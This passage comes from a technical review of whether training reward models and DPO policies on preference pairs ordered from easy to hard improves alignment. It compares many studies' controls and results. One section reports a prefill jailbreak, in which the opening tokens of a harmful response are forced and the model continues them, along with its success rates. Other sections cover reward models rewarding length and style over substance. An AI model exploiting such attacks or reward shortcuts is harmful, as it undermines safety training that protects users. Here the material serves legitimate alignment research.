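Lin and colleagues also sorted pairs by the score difference between the two responses, using three sources of scores: an outside 70-billion-parameter reward model, the policy's implicit rewards, and the reward model in training. Training always started with the quarter of pairs with the widest differences. They did this once with random pairs only and once with all four kinds. The table averages the reported win rates over the three models and three tasks.

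| Order | Random pairs only | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Not sorted by difficulty | 87.3% | No such run |
| Whole stages in random order | No such run | 86.6% |
| Sorted by an outside reward model | 88.4% | 91.0% |
| Sorted by the policy's implicit rewards | 88.7% | 91.1% |
| Sorted by the reward model in training | 90.2% | 92.8% |
| Staged by how the pairs were built | No such run | 93.4% |

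The first column is the closest to a direct test of sorting, because all four methods used the same number of random pairs. Sorting raised the average win rate by one to three points, much less than the seven-point gap between easy-to-hard and disordered stages. With LLaMA-3-8B, however, sorting by the outside model lowered the harmlessness win rate from 88% to 85%.

Sorting by the outside model's scores gave the smallest gain, perhaps because those scores don't reflect what the reward model in training has already learned. But sorting by the reward model's own scores takes a lot of compute. The reward model has to score the remaining pairs again before each new stage, which adds up to two and a quarter passes over the whole dataset.

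All three methods use the absolute difference between the scores, so a pair that the reward model confidently ranks the wrong way round counts as easy and comes early. Such pairs also have the largest gradient weights. The gain could therefore come from training early on some of the model's worst errors or on its easiest successes.

Strict sorting does not seem necessary. The stages that Lin and colleagues built from instructions overlapped substantially in score difference, while the stages sorted by the reward model hardly overlapped, yet both approaches worked about equally well on the same data. Lin and colleagues suggest that a moderate range of difficulty within each stage may help the model generalise. Mixing difficulties would also limit lock-in, because the model would see some hard pairs early enough to correct a bad rule.

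### Accuracy on pairs that people found hard

An appendix to the same paper reports the reward models' accuracy on human-labelled pairs. Compared with conventional RLAIF, the curriculum raised LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy from 71% to 77% on harmlessness, from 76% to 81% on helpfulness and from 82% to 89% on summaries. It raised the 2B model's accuracy by three to nine points.

Lin and colleagues also broke accuracy down by the annotators' confidence. The curriculum-trained reward model was more accurate at all four confidence levels, most noticeably at the two lowest. If low confidence indicates a small margin, this result fits the optimistic hypothesis better than lock-in.

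However, the comparison was only with conventional RLAIF, whose reward model trained on only random pairs. The two reward models therefore differed in their data as well as in the order, and the improvement could have come from cleaner labels in three of the four stages. The appendix does not include the same breakdown for the disordered and reversed runs, which would have isolated the effect of stage order. It also does not separate pairs in which the longer response was better from those in which it was worse, so reliance on length could have gone unnoticed.

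### Reward models for logical formulas

*RESTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) included the control that Curriculum-RLAIF lacks. The task was to translate engineering requirements from English into signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "whenever the speed exceeds 40, the engine must slow down within four seconds". The researchers used the Bradley–Terry loss to train four reward models based on LLaMA 3-8B, each scoring a different aspect of a formula. The table gives the share of pairs each model ranked correctly, averaged over two datasets.

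| What the reward model judges | Easy to hard | Shuffled | Hard to easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the basic statements match | 79.3% | 76.2% | 73.9% |
| Whether the meaning matches the English | 81.3% | 77.6% | 75.3% |
| Whether the length is right | 80.4% | 76.1% | 73.3% |
| Whether the formula resembles the correct one | 83.1% | 78.4% | 76.8% |

Easy-to-hard order beat shuffled order by three to five points for every reward model on both datasets, and hard-to-easy order always came last. Each reward model trained for five passes, so the advantage did not depend on seeing each pair only once. Fang and colleagues report only one accuracy for each setting, but the ranking is the same in all eight comparisons.

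These results are also hard to explain by saying that sorting merely postpones wrong labels. For length and resemblance, a formula computes the labels by comparing each response with a known correct answer, so the recorded preference is never reversed. Sorting helped at least as much for these two as for the others, which depend on language models to extract statements or rephrase formulas. Postponing noisy labels could still be part of the explanation, because the reward model never sees the correct answer and some preferences may be unpredictable without it. A pair about a long formula, for example, could act as noise in training even when its label is correct.

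Fang and colleagues sorted pairs by how simple the requirement was rather than by margin. A pair counted as easy if, for example, the correct formula was short or contained few basic statements. Two responses to a simple requirement can be nearly equal in quality, and two responses to a complicated one can be far apart, so the experiment supports starting with simple prompts but does not test starting with wide margins.

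### Reward models that write out their reasoning

A larger experiment found a much smaller effect. *mR3* (2025) trained reward models on 100,000 examples in 72 languages to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The models learn by imitating a stronger model's written judgements, so the loss contains no predicted margin. The developers ranked examples mainly by how often a weaker model judged them correctly in five attempts, after removing those it judged correctly every time.

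With a 4-billion-parameter model, easy-to-hard order averaged 82.1 points over seven benchmarks, random order 81.7 and hard-to-easy order 81.6. Repeated runs typically varied by about 0.3 points on a benchmark, so these orders were nearly equal. Easy-to-hard order was slightly worse than random order on a test of toxic content. Sorting by difficulty can also interact badly with another ordering rule. Putting English examples first scored 81.6 when combined with hard-to-easy order, but 80.3, the lowest score of all, when combined with easy-to-hard order.

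The small effect may be due to the different loss, the narrow range of difficulty or the different way of measuring difficulty. Together with the *RESTL* result, it suggests that easy-to-hard order improves accuracy over a real shuffle by between almost nothing and about five points. Neither study measured the benefit on small-margin pairs.

Other developers use easy-first training as part of a larger method. *VA-Judger* (2026) describes a model for comparing video clips that have sound. The model trains first on pairs of clips from different generators, where the gap in quality is wide, and then on harder pairs. The easy stage also teaches the model the format of its answers, so it might help even if the order of margins made no difference. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) trains models that score single steps of reasoning. It discards pairs with a negative margin and applies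 a margin curriculum to the rest.

### A benchmark that separates substance from style

Most studies of training order test reward models on pairs like those they trained on, so they can miss a model's reliance on a coarse heuristic. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) designed *RM-Bench* to expose such reliance. The chosen and rejected responses usually come from the same model, so a reward model can't identify the better one just by preferring a stronger model's style. In chat, the rejected response contains a planted factual error that human annotators checked. In mathematics and code, one response is correct and the other is not.

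In one example about Schrödinger's cat, the correct response says that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model scored the correct response 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a clause to the end of the wrong response raised its score to 4.66, higher than the correct response's.

Such pairs solve the problem of unreliable labels on close comparisons, because the responses differ little in wording but one is clearly wrong. They aren't small-margin pairs in the usual sense, since an annotator who knows some physics would see a wide gap in quality. They test whether a reward model can detect a subtle difference, not whether it can rank two good answers.

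The table gives accuracy on *RM-Bench*'s three groups of pairs, which differ in whether length and formatting favour the correct response:

| Reward model | Style favours the correct response | Same style | Style favours the wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6% | 67.1% | 34.9% |
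| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Skywork had the best overall average of nearly 40 models, but it did worse than guessing on pairs where the worse response was longer or more formatted. Its accuracy on these pairs was only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. Thirteen of the 20 best models scored below 50% on these pairs. SOLAR is an exception that favours short or plain responses.

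We can compare the strength of the two signals by converting accuracy to log-odds, the scale on which score differences add in the Bradley–Terry model. With equal styles, Skywork's 74.7% corresponds to log-odds of 1.1 in favour of the correct response. A helpful style adds about 1.0, and a misleading one subtracts about 1.2. Style therefore had roughly as much influence as correctness for Skywork, and a little over half as much for Nemotron.

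### Length and style cues in newer tests

More recent work finds that these cues persist. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on the *RM-Bench* pairs where style favours the wrong response and measured accuracies between 45% and 60%. It also built a test from human votes on chatbot responses, using cases where style conflicts with the human preference, and accuracy there ranged from 20% to 51%. Two of the five models had scored about 10 and 13 points lower in the original *RM-Bench* tests, so the new *RM-Bench* figures do not necessarily show progress since 2024.

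Reward models can learn a length bias from preference data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that longer responses are over-represented among the chosen ones, and lists other biases, including those toward confident answers and agreement with the user. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies five simple cues: length, number of paragraphs, overlapping words, exclamation marks and bold text. An order experiment that checked only length could miss a reward model that had learned to rely on one of the others.

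Attempts to remove a cue can also fail on new data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between response length and the scores of an 8B reward model from the Allen Institute for AI on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. After a correction meant to reduce the influence of length, the correlation rose to 0.44. A correlation alone doesn't prove bias, since better responses may be longer, but the rise shows that the correction didn't transfer to this benchmark as intended.

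*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests fine distinctions without separating pairs by style. For most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The best model listed averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at rejecting off-topic responses but only 66.3% at checking whether responses followed exact instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". Most other leading models scored between 35% and 55% on such instructions.

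One part of *RewardBench 2* tests predicted margins directly. It uses questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. To do well, a reward model must score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups must be wider than the spread among the correct answers. A model that rewards an irrelevant feature would spread out the scores of the correct answers, so it could do poorly even if it ranked every wrong answer below them.

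Lin and colleagues, Fang and colleagues, and *mR3* compared training orders without using *RM-Bench* or *RewardBench 2*. These benchmarks show that current reward models rely on coarse heuristics, but not that training order caused this reliance. Developers usually shuffle their pairs, so it probably arises without any sorting. No one has tested whether easy-to-hard order strengthens or weakens it in reward models for language.

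A reward model that scores well on a benchmark may still not train a good policy in reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy can mislead when the benchmark's prompts and responses differ from those the reward model will score during policy training. Across several tasks, *RM-Bench* accuracy had a correlation of 0.55 with the resulting policies' performance ($p = 0.07$), compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench. An order study would therefore also need to test its reward models on pairs of responses from the policy.

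### Whether a learned cue can be removed

*BiasReducer* offers some indirect evidence on whether later training can remove a coarse heuristic. Liu, Miao and colleagues trained finished reward models further on a mixture of ordinary pairs and pairs that differed in a chosen attribute, such as length. On the *RM-Bench* pairs where style favours the wrong response, this raised average accuracy only from 52.5% to 54.5%. Another retraining method raised it to 56.8%.

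They did better by changing only the last layer, which turns the model's internal features into a score. For each cue, they found the direction in which the features vary with it and made the score depend less on that direction. Average accuracy on the same pairs rose to 60.8%. On the test built from human votes, it rose by 18 points, although ignoring a misleading cue would bring a model from 20% to about 50% without it judging quality any better.

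At least part of the problem therefore lies in how the last layer weighs its features, as in the two-feature model. The features needed to judge substance remain, so permanent lock-in is less likely in principle. But the small gains from retraining suggest that ordinary training on corrective pairs may remove a cue slowly, even when changing the weights directly works immediately.

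## Order experiments on policies trained directly on preferences

DPO trains the policy without a separate reward model, so the order of the pairs affects the policy directly. Developers can also replace the reference policy as training moves from easy pairs to hard ones. Several studies changed the order and the reference policy together, and either change could raise a policy's scores.

### Extra pairs, sorted order and new references

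The approach began with Curri-DPO, which Pattnaik and colleagues introduced in 2024. It trains in three rounds, starting with pairs of the best and worst responses and ending with pairs of the best and second-best. The policy trained in each round becomes the reference for the next. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B on 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had rated the responses, and Mistral-7B on 5,000 from OpenAssistant, where people had rated them.

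This method differs from ordinary DPO on the best–worst pairs in that it adds two pairs per prompt, sorts the pairs and updates the reference model. Control runs help to separate the effects of these three changes. In this table, MT-Bench is GPT-4's score out of 10 on 80 two-turn questions, and the win rate is against the model before DPO, averaged over three sets of prompts.

| Training | Zephyr, MT-Bench | Zephyr, win rate | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, win rate |
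|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best–worst pairs only | 7.08 | 86.5% | 5.32 | 70.4% |
| All three pairs, shuffled | 6.91 | 79.4% | 5.44 | 67.1% |
| Sorted, one continuous run | 7.04 | 75.1% | 5.39 | 67.7% |
| Sorted, separate rounds, original reference | 6.94 | 83.3% | 5.36 | 69.1% |
| Sorted, separate rounds, new reference each round | 7.43 | 88.6% | 5.71 | 76.2% |

Adding the extra pairs in shuffled order lowered the win rate for both models. Sorting them into separate rounds brought it back up by four points for Zephyr and two for Mistral. Updating the reference model then added five points for Zephyr and seven for Mistral, and accounted for nearly all of the gain on MT-Bench. Updating the reference model therefore seems to have mattered more than the order.

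Compared with shuffling, sorting the pairs within one continuous run raised Zephyr's MT-Bench score from 6.91 to 7.04 but lowered its win rate by about four points. Sorting by the original model's log-probabilities instead of GPT-4's ratings improved both, to 7.11 and 81.1%. The linear decay of the learning rate may have limited the gains from a continuous run. The last third of such a run gets only about 12% of the total step size, whereas separate rounds probably restart the schedule and give the hard pairs larger steps. The paper describes the continuous run as sorted in its methods section but as randomly batched in its results, so these scores may not measure the effect of sorting.

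These differences are hard to judge because the tests are small. One of the prompt sets has 80 questions, so its win rates have a standard error of about four points, and another has 218. Pattnaik and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.04 on MT-Bench, but do not make clear whether they retrained the models or only repeated the judging. Updating the reference did not improve every score. In separate rounds sorted by log-probabilities, it raised Zephyr's average win rate from 81.6% to 87.0% but lowered its MT-Bench score from 7.36 to 7.01.

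They also trained Tulu, a 13-billion-parameter model, in the reverse order, from hard pairs to easy ones. Easy-to-hard training beat the reverse order by 3 to 6 points on the three prompt sets and by 0.07 on MT-Bench. The reversed run did about as well as training on the best–worst pairs alone, or slightly worse. Lin and colleagues found much the same with reward models. In both experiments the reversed runs ended with the easiest pairs, which may have undone what the models had learned from the hard ones. The Tulu comparison didn't include a run with shuffled pairs, so it can't show whether the easy-to-hard order helped or the reverse order hurt.

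### A new reference also weakens the penalty

Updating the reference could help for a reason that has nothing to do with order. In the exact solution behind DPO, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose that each of three rounds reaches this solution for the same scores and starts from the previous round's policy. The final policy is then

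$$\pi_3(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{3r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A single round with the penalty strength $\beta$ cut to a third would give the same policy as three rounds at the original $\beta$. Each round penalises only the distance from the previous round's policy, so the model can end up much further from where it began. In practice, rounds stop short of the exact solution and use different pairs, but the effect should be in the same direction.

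An experimenter could rule this out by updating the reference during shuffled training, or by keeping the original reference and using a smaller $\beta$. The main comparison in Curri-DPO includes neither run, but a later study includes one close to the first.

### Hard prompts and close pairs

Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that a pair's difficulty depends on the prompt as well as the margin. They found that ordinary DPO's win rate was 22 points lower on complex prompts with similar responses than on simple prompts with clearly different ones.

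To measure a prompt's complexity, they had the original model write ten responses and used another language model to calculate how predictable each one was. The more these values varied, the more complex they considered the prompt. This measure correlated at 0.68 with human ratings of complexity and only 0.12 with the margin, which they took from GPT-4's ratings. They then divided the prompts into three levels of complexity and the pairs into three levels of closeness, for nine cells in total.

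They tried four of the many ways to go through such a grid from easy to hard. In each cell below, the first digit is the prompt's difficulty and the second is the pair's, both from 1 (easy) to 3 (hard).

| Order | Sequence of cells |
|---|---|
| Prompt first | 11, 12, 13, 21, 22, 23, 31, 32, 33 |
| Pair first | 11, 21, 31, 12, 22, 32, 13, 23, 33 |
| Diagonal, simpler prompts first in a tie | 11, 12, 21, 13, 22, 31, 23, 32, 33 |
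| Diagonal, clearer pairs first in a tie | 11, 21, 12, 31, 22, 13, 32, 23, 33 |

#### The gradient-variance argument

The case for using both measures rests on noise in the gradient. Each pair's gradient is a weight $w$, which depends on its predicted margin, times a direction $g$. If the two vary independently, the variance is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[w]^2\,\text{Tr}\,\text{Var}(g) + \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g\rVert^2\big]\,\text{Var}(w)$$

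Li and colleagues argue that complex prompts increase the first term, because the model gives inconsistent probabilities to responses it doesn't understand well. They argue that close pairs increase the second, because their predicted margins stay near zero and the weight fluctuates between 0 and 1. If they are right, sorting by margin alone would control only one source of noise.

The claim about close pairs is doubtful. The weight is near one half when the predicted margin is near zero, and it gets close to 0 or 1 only when the margin is wide. The paper's measurements also seem to contradict the claim. At each level of prompt complexity, the variance was 1.7 to 2 times as high for the most distinct pairs as for the least distinct, though the labels in that table may refer to difficulty instead of distinctness. Higher variance would make sense, since responses that differ a lot tend to have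 a larger $g$. The formal result is also only a lower bound, and reducing a lower bound doesn't guarantee a less noisy gradient.

#### A control with random stages

The experiments are more convincing than the argument. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and Qwen2.5-7B on OpenAssistant, with five random seeds each. Their control assigned pairs to stages at random but, like the sorted runs, replaced the reference model whenever the policy had drifted a set distance from it. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures win rate against GPT-4, corrected for response length.

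| Training | UltraFeedback, MT-Bench | UltraFeedback, AlpacaEval | OpenAssistant, MT-Bench | OpenAssistant, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 8.15 | 28.6% | 7.68 | 24.2% |
| Random stages | 8.08 | 27.8% | 7.60 | 23.2% |
| Sorted by prompt only | 8.12 | 29.3% | 7.65 | 24.8% |
| Sorted by margin only | 8.28 | 32.1% | 7.82 | 27.5% |
| Best of the four grid orders | 8.48 | 35.1% | 8.02 | 30.5% |

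Sorting by margin beat random stages by 4.3 points on AlpacaEval for both models. The standard deviation across seeds was less than one point, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. Longer responses probably don't explain it either, since the test corrects for length. Sorting by prompt alone added only 1.5 points. The diagonal orders, which combined both measures, did best.

The random-stage run is also close to the control that Curri-DPO lacked, because it updates the reference without sorting. It did slightly worse than ordinary DPO, so a weaker penalty did not help by itself here. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to shifts in the data between the random stages. That seems unlikely, because random groups of about 7,000 pairs would differ only by chance.

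They also set the order during training, moving the model after each stage to the cell where its loss on held-out pairs had fallen most. The resulting order was close to one of the diagonal orders. It raised the best scores in the table by 0.3 to 0.5 points on AlpacaEval, less than the variation between seeds.

#### Sorting can change how much each pair counts

The random-stage control doesn't remove the effect of the learning rate, which rose for the first tenth of training and then fell along a cosine curve. If one schedule covered the whole run, the first third of training had 54% of the total step size and the last third had about 7%. Sorting by margin would then have cut the share of the total step size for the third of pairs with the smallest margins from 33% to about 7%. Those pairs probably have the most wrong labels, so the gain could come from nearly ignoring them. Training with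 a constant learning rate would test this.

Another of their experiments gives some evidence against an explanation based only on noise. Reversing a random 20% of the labels lowered ordinary DPO's MT-Bench score by 0.47 but the diagonal order's by only 0.30. They say the curriculum filters out noise, but their difficulty measure is the absolute difference between two ratings, so a reversed pair keeps its place in the order. The random reversals are therefore spread over all the stages, and postponing or down-weighting the hard pairs would affect the reversed pairs no more than the rest. Sorting must have made the policy more robust in some other way, perhaps by giving it a strong early signal from the many easy pairs with correct labels.

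The advantage over ordinary DPO grew from 4.2 points in the easiest cell of the test set to 12.8 in the hardest. The experiment did not measure whether this growth reflects a better ability to distinguish close responses, though it may. A test cell's closeness describes two existing responses in the dataset, while the win rate compares new responses that the two policies wrote. A policy could write better answers to those prompts without being any better at ranking the original pair. Ordinary DPO also had more room for improvement in the hardest cell.

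### Safety training with reliable labels

If sorting helps mainly by postponing wrong labels, it should help less when nearly all the labels are right. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used a language model to clean preference pairs, then trained models on them to refuse harmful requests. In one source dataset, 82% of the "chosen" responses were unsafe, and in the other, 87% of the "rejected" responses were safe but had been marked as less helpful. Kumar et al. kept only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, about 11,000 out of 93,000.

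Every remaining pair therefore has a clear gap in safety, and difficulty means something else here. Before training, the model answers each prompt, and an outside program turns this answer $\hat y$ and the two responses into vectors $e$ that represent their meaning. The difficulty score is the difference in similarity:

$$m = \cos(e_{\hat y}, e_{y_c}) - \cos(e_{\hat y}, e_{y_r})$$

A high score means the model's answer already resembles the safe response, so the pair comes early. For example, if the model explains how to hide a licence plate when asked, its answer resembles the unsafe response, so the pair comes late. This score ranks all pairs on one scale, whereas Curri-DPO sorts them within each prompt. The order also depends on the model, because the score is based on the model's own answers.

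Kumar and colleagues trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose safety training had been removed, using three seeds for each. Their fixed easy-to-hard run used the same data, number of steps and original reference model as ordinary DPO, so it isolates the effect of order. The averages below cover all three models. Harmful responses were measured on prompts from three outside benchmarks, and accuracy is the share of held-out pairs for which the policy gave the safe response a higher probability.

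| Training | New references? | Harmful responses | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | No | 23.5% | 86.2% |
| Fixed easy-to-hard order | No | 19.3% | 86.3% |
| Growing pool, easy pairs first | No | 13.9% | 86.2% |
| Curri-DPO stages | Yes | 19.1% | 88.1% |
| Stages with a growing pool in each | Yes | 9.9% | 88.0% |

Order alone reduced harmful responses by about four points but hardly changed accuracy on held-out pairs. It seems to have affected how widely the policy applied what it had learned, rather than how well it ranked pairs like those in training. The reduction stands out from the variation between seeds on only two of the models. On one benchmark, Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful responses fell from 45.9% with ordinary DPO to 41.2% with ordering, but the standard deviation for ordinary DPO was 10.3 points, so the drop could easily be chance. LLaMA-3-8B's rate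 on the same benchmark fell from 15.6% to 8.5%, with standard deviations of one point or less.

#### How a growing pool favours easy pairs

The growing pool reduced harmful responses much more than the fixed order did, but it also changes how often the model sees each pair. At a fraction $t$ of the way through training, it draws at random from roughly the easiest $\sqrt{t}$ of the data. A pair of difficulty $d$, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, enters the pool at $t = d^2$. Its expected number of draws, relative to the average, is

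$$\int_{d^2}^{1} \frac{dt}{\sqrt{t}} = 2(1-d)$$

The easiest tenth of the pairs therefore supplies 19% of the draws and the hardest tenth only 1%. This method selects pairs as much as it orders them, so its larger gain may come from repeating easy pairs or nearly leaving out the hardest ones. The final method in the table uses a growing pool inside each of three stages, so it gives every third of the data equal time but still favours the easier pairs within each third.

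That method also made the policy much more confident. The average gap between its log-probabilities for safe and unsafe responses grew to about 2.5 times that of ordinary DPO, with a jump at each change of reference. Kumar and colleagues suggest that each new level of difficulty provides a new training signal. The weaker penalty could explain the wider gap just as well, since three rounds with new references could widen it up to threefold even if the order of the pairs didn't change.

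When trained on three quarters of the pairs, the full method matched or beat ordinary DPO on every model. With half the pairs, it still did better on LLaMA-3-8B but did worse on Qwen3-8B, where it averaged 46% harmful responses, compared with 33% for ordinary DPO. Each of these runs used only one seed.

#### Signs of a coarse rule for refusing

Safety training might also teach a policy a coarse heuristic, such as only beginning with a refusal or refusing anything that sounds dangerous. Kumar and colleagues tested for the first by starting the model's answer with the first 20 tokens of a harmful response and letting it continue. A policy whose safety depended on its opening words would complete the harmful response. This attack succeeded 45% of the time on average after ordinary DPO, 41% after fixed easy-to-hard training, and 23% after the full method. On Qwen3-8B, the fixed order made almost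 no difference. Sorting therefore did not make the policy more dependent on its opening words.

They tested for the second heuristic with harmless questions that sound dangerous. Models trained with the full method wrongly refused about 1% of these or fewer, similar to models trained with ordinary DPO. The paper doesn't report this result for the fixed order alone, but these results show no sign that easy-first training taught the models to react to alarming words.

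### An easy start before random sampling

Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models*, sorted pairs of images instead of text. They generated up to 500 images for each prompt and used a reward model to rank them by fit to the prompt, visual appeal or predicted human preference. They defined easy pairs as those far apart in the ranking, although in their experiments they used the difference in reward instead of rank.

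Training began with the pairs that had the widest gaps, and closer pairs were added every 400 iterations, in four steps. The pool was complete after 1,600 iterations, and pairs were drawn from it at random for the remaining 8,400. The control, ordinary DPO, used random sampling for all 10,000 iterations. The two runs differed only in the first 16% of training, so the pairs each model saw last can't explain the difference between them. The learning rate was constant, so the closest pairs were not trained at a lower rate than the rest.

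Starting with easy pairs gave a higher reward in all 12 comparisons between the two methods, which covered two image generators, two sets of prompts and three kinds of reward. The gains ranged from 0.3% to 8%. Several were many times larger than the spread over three training runs, but others, such as a rise from 0.2672 to 0.2681 in predicted human preference, were smaller. With only five images per prompt, the gains were all under 1%.

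Wrong labels probably don't explain these gains, because the reward model that labelled the pairs also scored the final images. The labels are therefore consistent with the test, even if they don't match human taste. But if the reward model relied on a superficial feature, a generator that learned the same feature would score well.

Human ratings reduce that risk somewhat. Nine people, who did not know which method had made which image, gave images from easy-start training higher average ratings than images from ordinary DPO in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 0.8 points out of 5. The raters were collaborators, friends or relatives of the researchers, so their ratings are less independent than strangers' ratings would be.

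Croitoru and colleagues also describe dropping pairs whose gap is below a minimum, to keep the generator from learning differences too small to mean anything or fitting the reward model's errors. If only the curriculum run had this cut-off, part of its advantage could come from leaving pairs out. But the printed algorithm sets the lower limit for the last group of pairs to zero, which would exclude only ties, so the cut-off may have made little difference.

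### When sorting by difficulty sorts by length

A study of replies to hotel reviews also isolates the effect of order, but it uses a poor measure of difficulty. Wang and Ge (2026), in *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with hotel managers' replies as the chosen responses. GPT-4 wrote most of the rejected responses, under instructions to ignore what research recommends for each kind of review. Wang and Ge sorted the pairs by difficulty, measured as how much more probable the manager's reply was than the rejected one under the reference model.

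Removing only the curriculum lowered similarity to the managers' replies from 0.209 to 0.186 for negative reviews and from 0.386 to 0.344 for positive ones. Both drops are statistically significant, but the results do not include the spread across training runs.

Wang and Ge define the difference using probabilities, not their logarithms. Like the log-probability gap that Wang, Song and colleagues used, this measure depends heavily on length. If each token had a probability of one half, a 50-token reply would have a probability of about $10^{-15}$ and a 100-token reply about $10^{-30}$. Pairs in which the manager's reply is short and predictable would therefore come first, whatever the difference in quality, and pairs in which the rejected reply is short would come last. The gain may be real, but it isn't good evidence for sorting by margin. Similarity to a manager's reply also doesn't show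 whether the model can tell a good reply from a slightly better one.

### The policy studies compared

The table also includes the mathematics experiment by Wang, Song and colleagues, who re-sorted their pairs before each pass. The last column compares easy-to-hard order with shuffled order unless otherwise noted.

| Study | Difficulty measure | Model | Data held constant? | Shuffled control | Reversed control | Test on small-margin pairs | Effect size |
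|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattnaik and colleagues | Rank gap within a prompt | Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B, Tulu-13B | Same pairs, but number of updates unclear | Yes, with the original reference (7B models) | Yes (Tulu) | No | Win rate +2 to +4 points in separate rounds; +3 to +6 over reversed |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4 rating gap, with or without prompt complexity | Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | Yes, in random stages | No | No, only win rates by difficulty of prompt and pair | AlpacaEval +4.3 points from margin alone |
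| Kumar and colleagues | Similarity of the model's own answer to each response | LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B, Yi-1.5-9B | Yes, for the fixed order | Yes | No | No | Harmful responses −4.2 points; pair accuracy +0.1 |
| Croitoru and colleagues | Reward gap between images | Stable Diffusion, Latent Consistency Model | Nearly; wide gaps more common in the first 16% | Yes | No | No | Reward +0.3% to +8% |
| Wang and Ge | Difference in likelihood | Llama 2 70B | Yes | Yes | No | No | Similarity to managers' replies +0.02 to +0.04 |
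| Wang, Song and colleagues | Reward gap plus the policy's log-probability gap | LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B, LLaMA3-8B | Yes | Yes | No | No | Accuracy +0.4 to +4.4 points |

Only some of these rows are relevant to lock-in. The safety study is the most relevant because it tested for reliance on coarse rules, and it found no increase after easy-first training. But its pairs all had a wide gap in safety, so it doesn't show what happens when two good answers differ slightly. In the image study, an easy start still improved results after 8,400 iterations of random sampling, which suggests that early training can have lasting effects. If the effect of starting on pairs that favoured a misleading cue lasted as long, it would cause the kind of harm expected from lock-in.

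In the dual-difficulty study, sorting still helped on a test that corrects for length, which is weaker evidence against lock-in on length. Correcting the final score can't show whether the policy would rank a longer, worse answer above a shorter, better one. The other three rows show whether sorted training improved the output, but they give little evidence about which cues the policy learned. A loss of fine distinctions at the end of training would explain the reversed run on Tulu at least as well as any benefit from an easy start.

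## Selecting, weighting and re-routing pairs by margin without relying on order

Sorting pairs from easy to hard often reduces the influence of the hardest ones, because the learning rate has usually fallen by the time training reaches them. If this explains why sorting helps, shuffled training should bring similar gains with any of three methods researchers have tried: dropping the hard pairs, giving them less weight or using them in a different way.

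### Dropping the hardest pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct test in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They measured a pair's difficulty by its DPO loss under policies trained on other pairs. They split a dataset in half, trained a policy on each half, scored the pairs in the opposite half, and repeated the process with three random splits. A high loss means that the trained policies gave the pair a small or negative predicted margin. The ranking was stable and correlated at 0.92–0.93 with the training step at which policies learned to rank a pair correctly. That step was similar across models and random seeds.

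They then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets in three ways: on all pairs in shuffled order, on all pairs from easy to hard, and on only the easiest 50–60% in shuffled order. The sorted runs improved at first and got worse once they reached the hard pairs. On UltraFeedback, the hard pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4 points on average. Sorted and shuffled easy pairs worked about equally well, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs. Sorting could make less difference here, though, because the easy half covers a narrower range of difficulty than the whole dataset.

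Their method, Selective DPO, trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback. This table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with and without the correction for length:

| Training | Mistral-7B, corrected | Mistral-7B, raw | Llama-3-8B, corrected | Llama-3-8B, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 15.1% | 12.5% | 18.2% | 15.5% |
| DPO with suspect labels reversed | 15.4% | 13.1% | 19.1% | 15.9% |
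| Selective DPO | 27.1% | 28.9% | 24.9% | 25.3% |

Gao and colleagues argue that the hard pairs are mostly too difficult for the model rather than mislabelled. As evidence, they reversed the labels of the hardest 40% and found no improvement. But reversing a group of labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong. Under the Bradley–Terry model, even the closest pairs have wrong labels less than half the time, so this test can't rule out ordinary label noise. The second row of the table is better evidence, because an outside reward model picked which labels to reverse. Reversing those labels gained at most one point, although the reward model may have missed many wrong labels.

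They also found that larger models could use more of the data, with the best share to keep rising from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. This fits their explanation, but label noise could also explain it. More of the correctly labelled pairs are easy for a better model, so wrong labels make up more of its hardest pairs, and a larger share of the data can be kept before those pairs are included.

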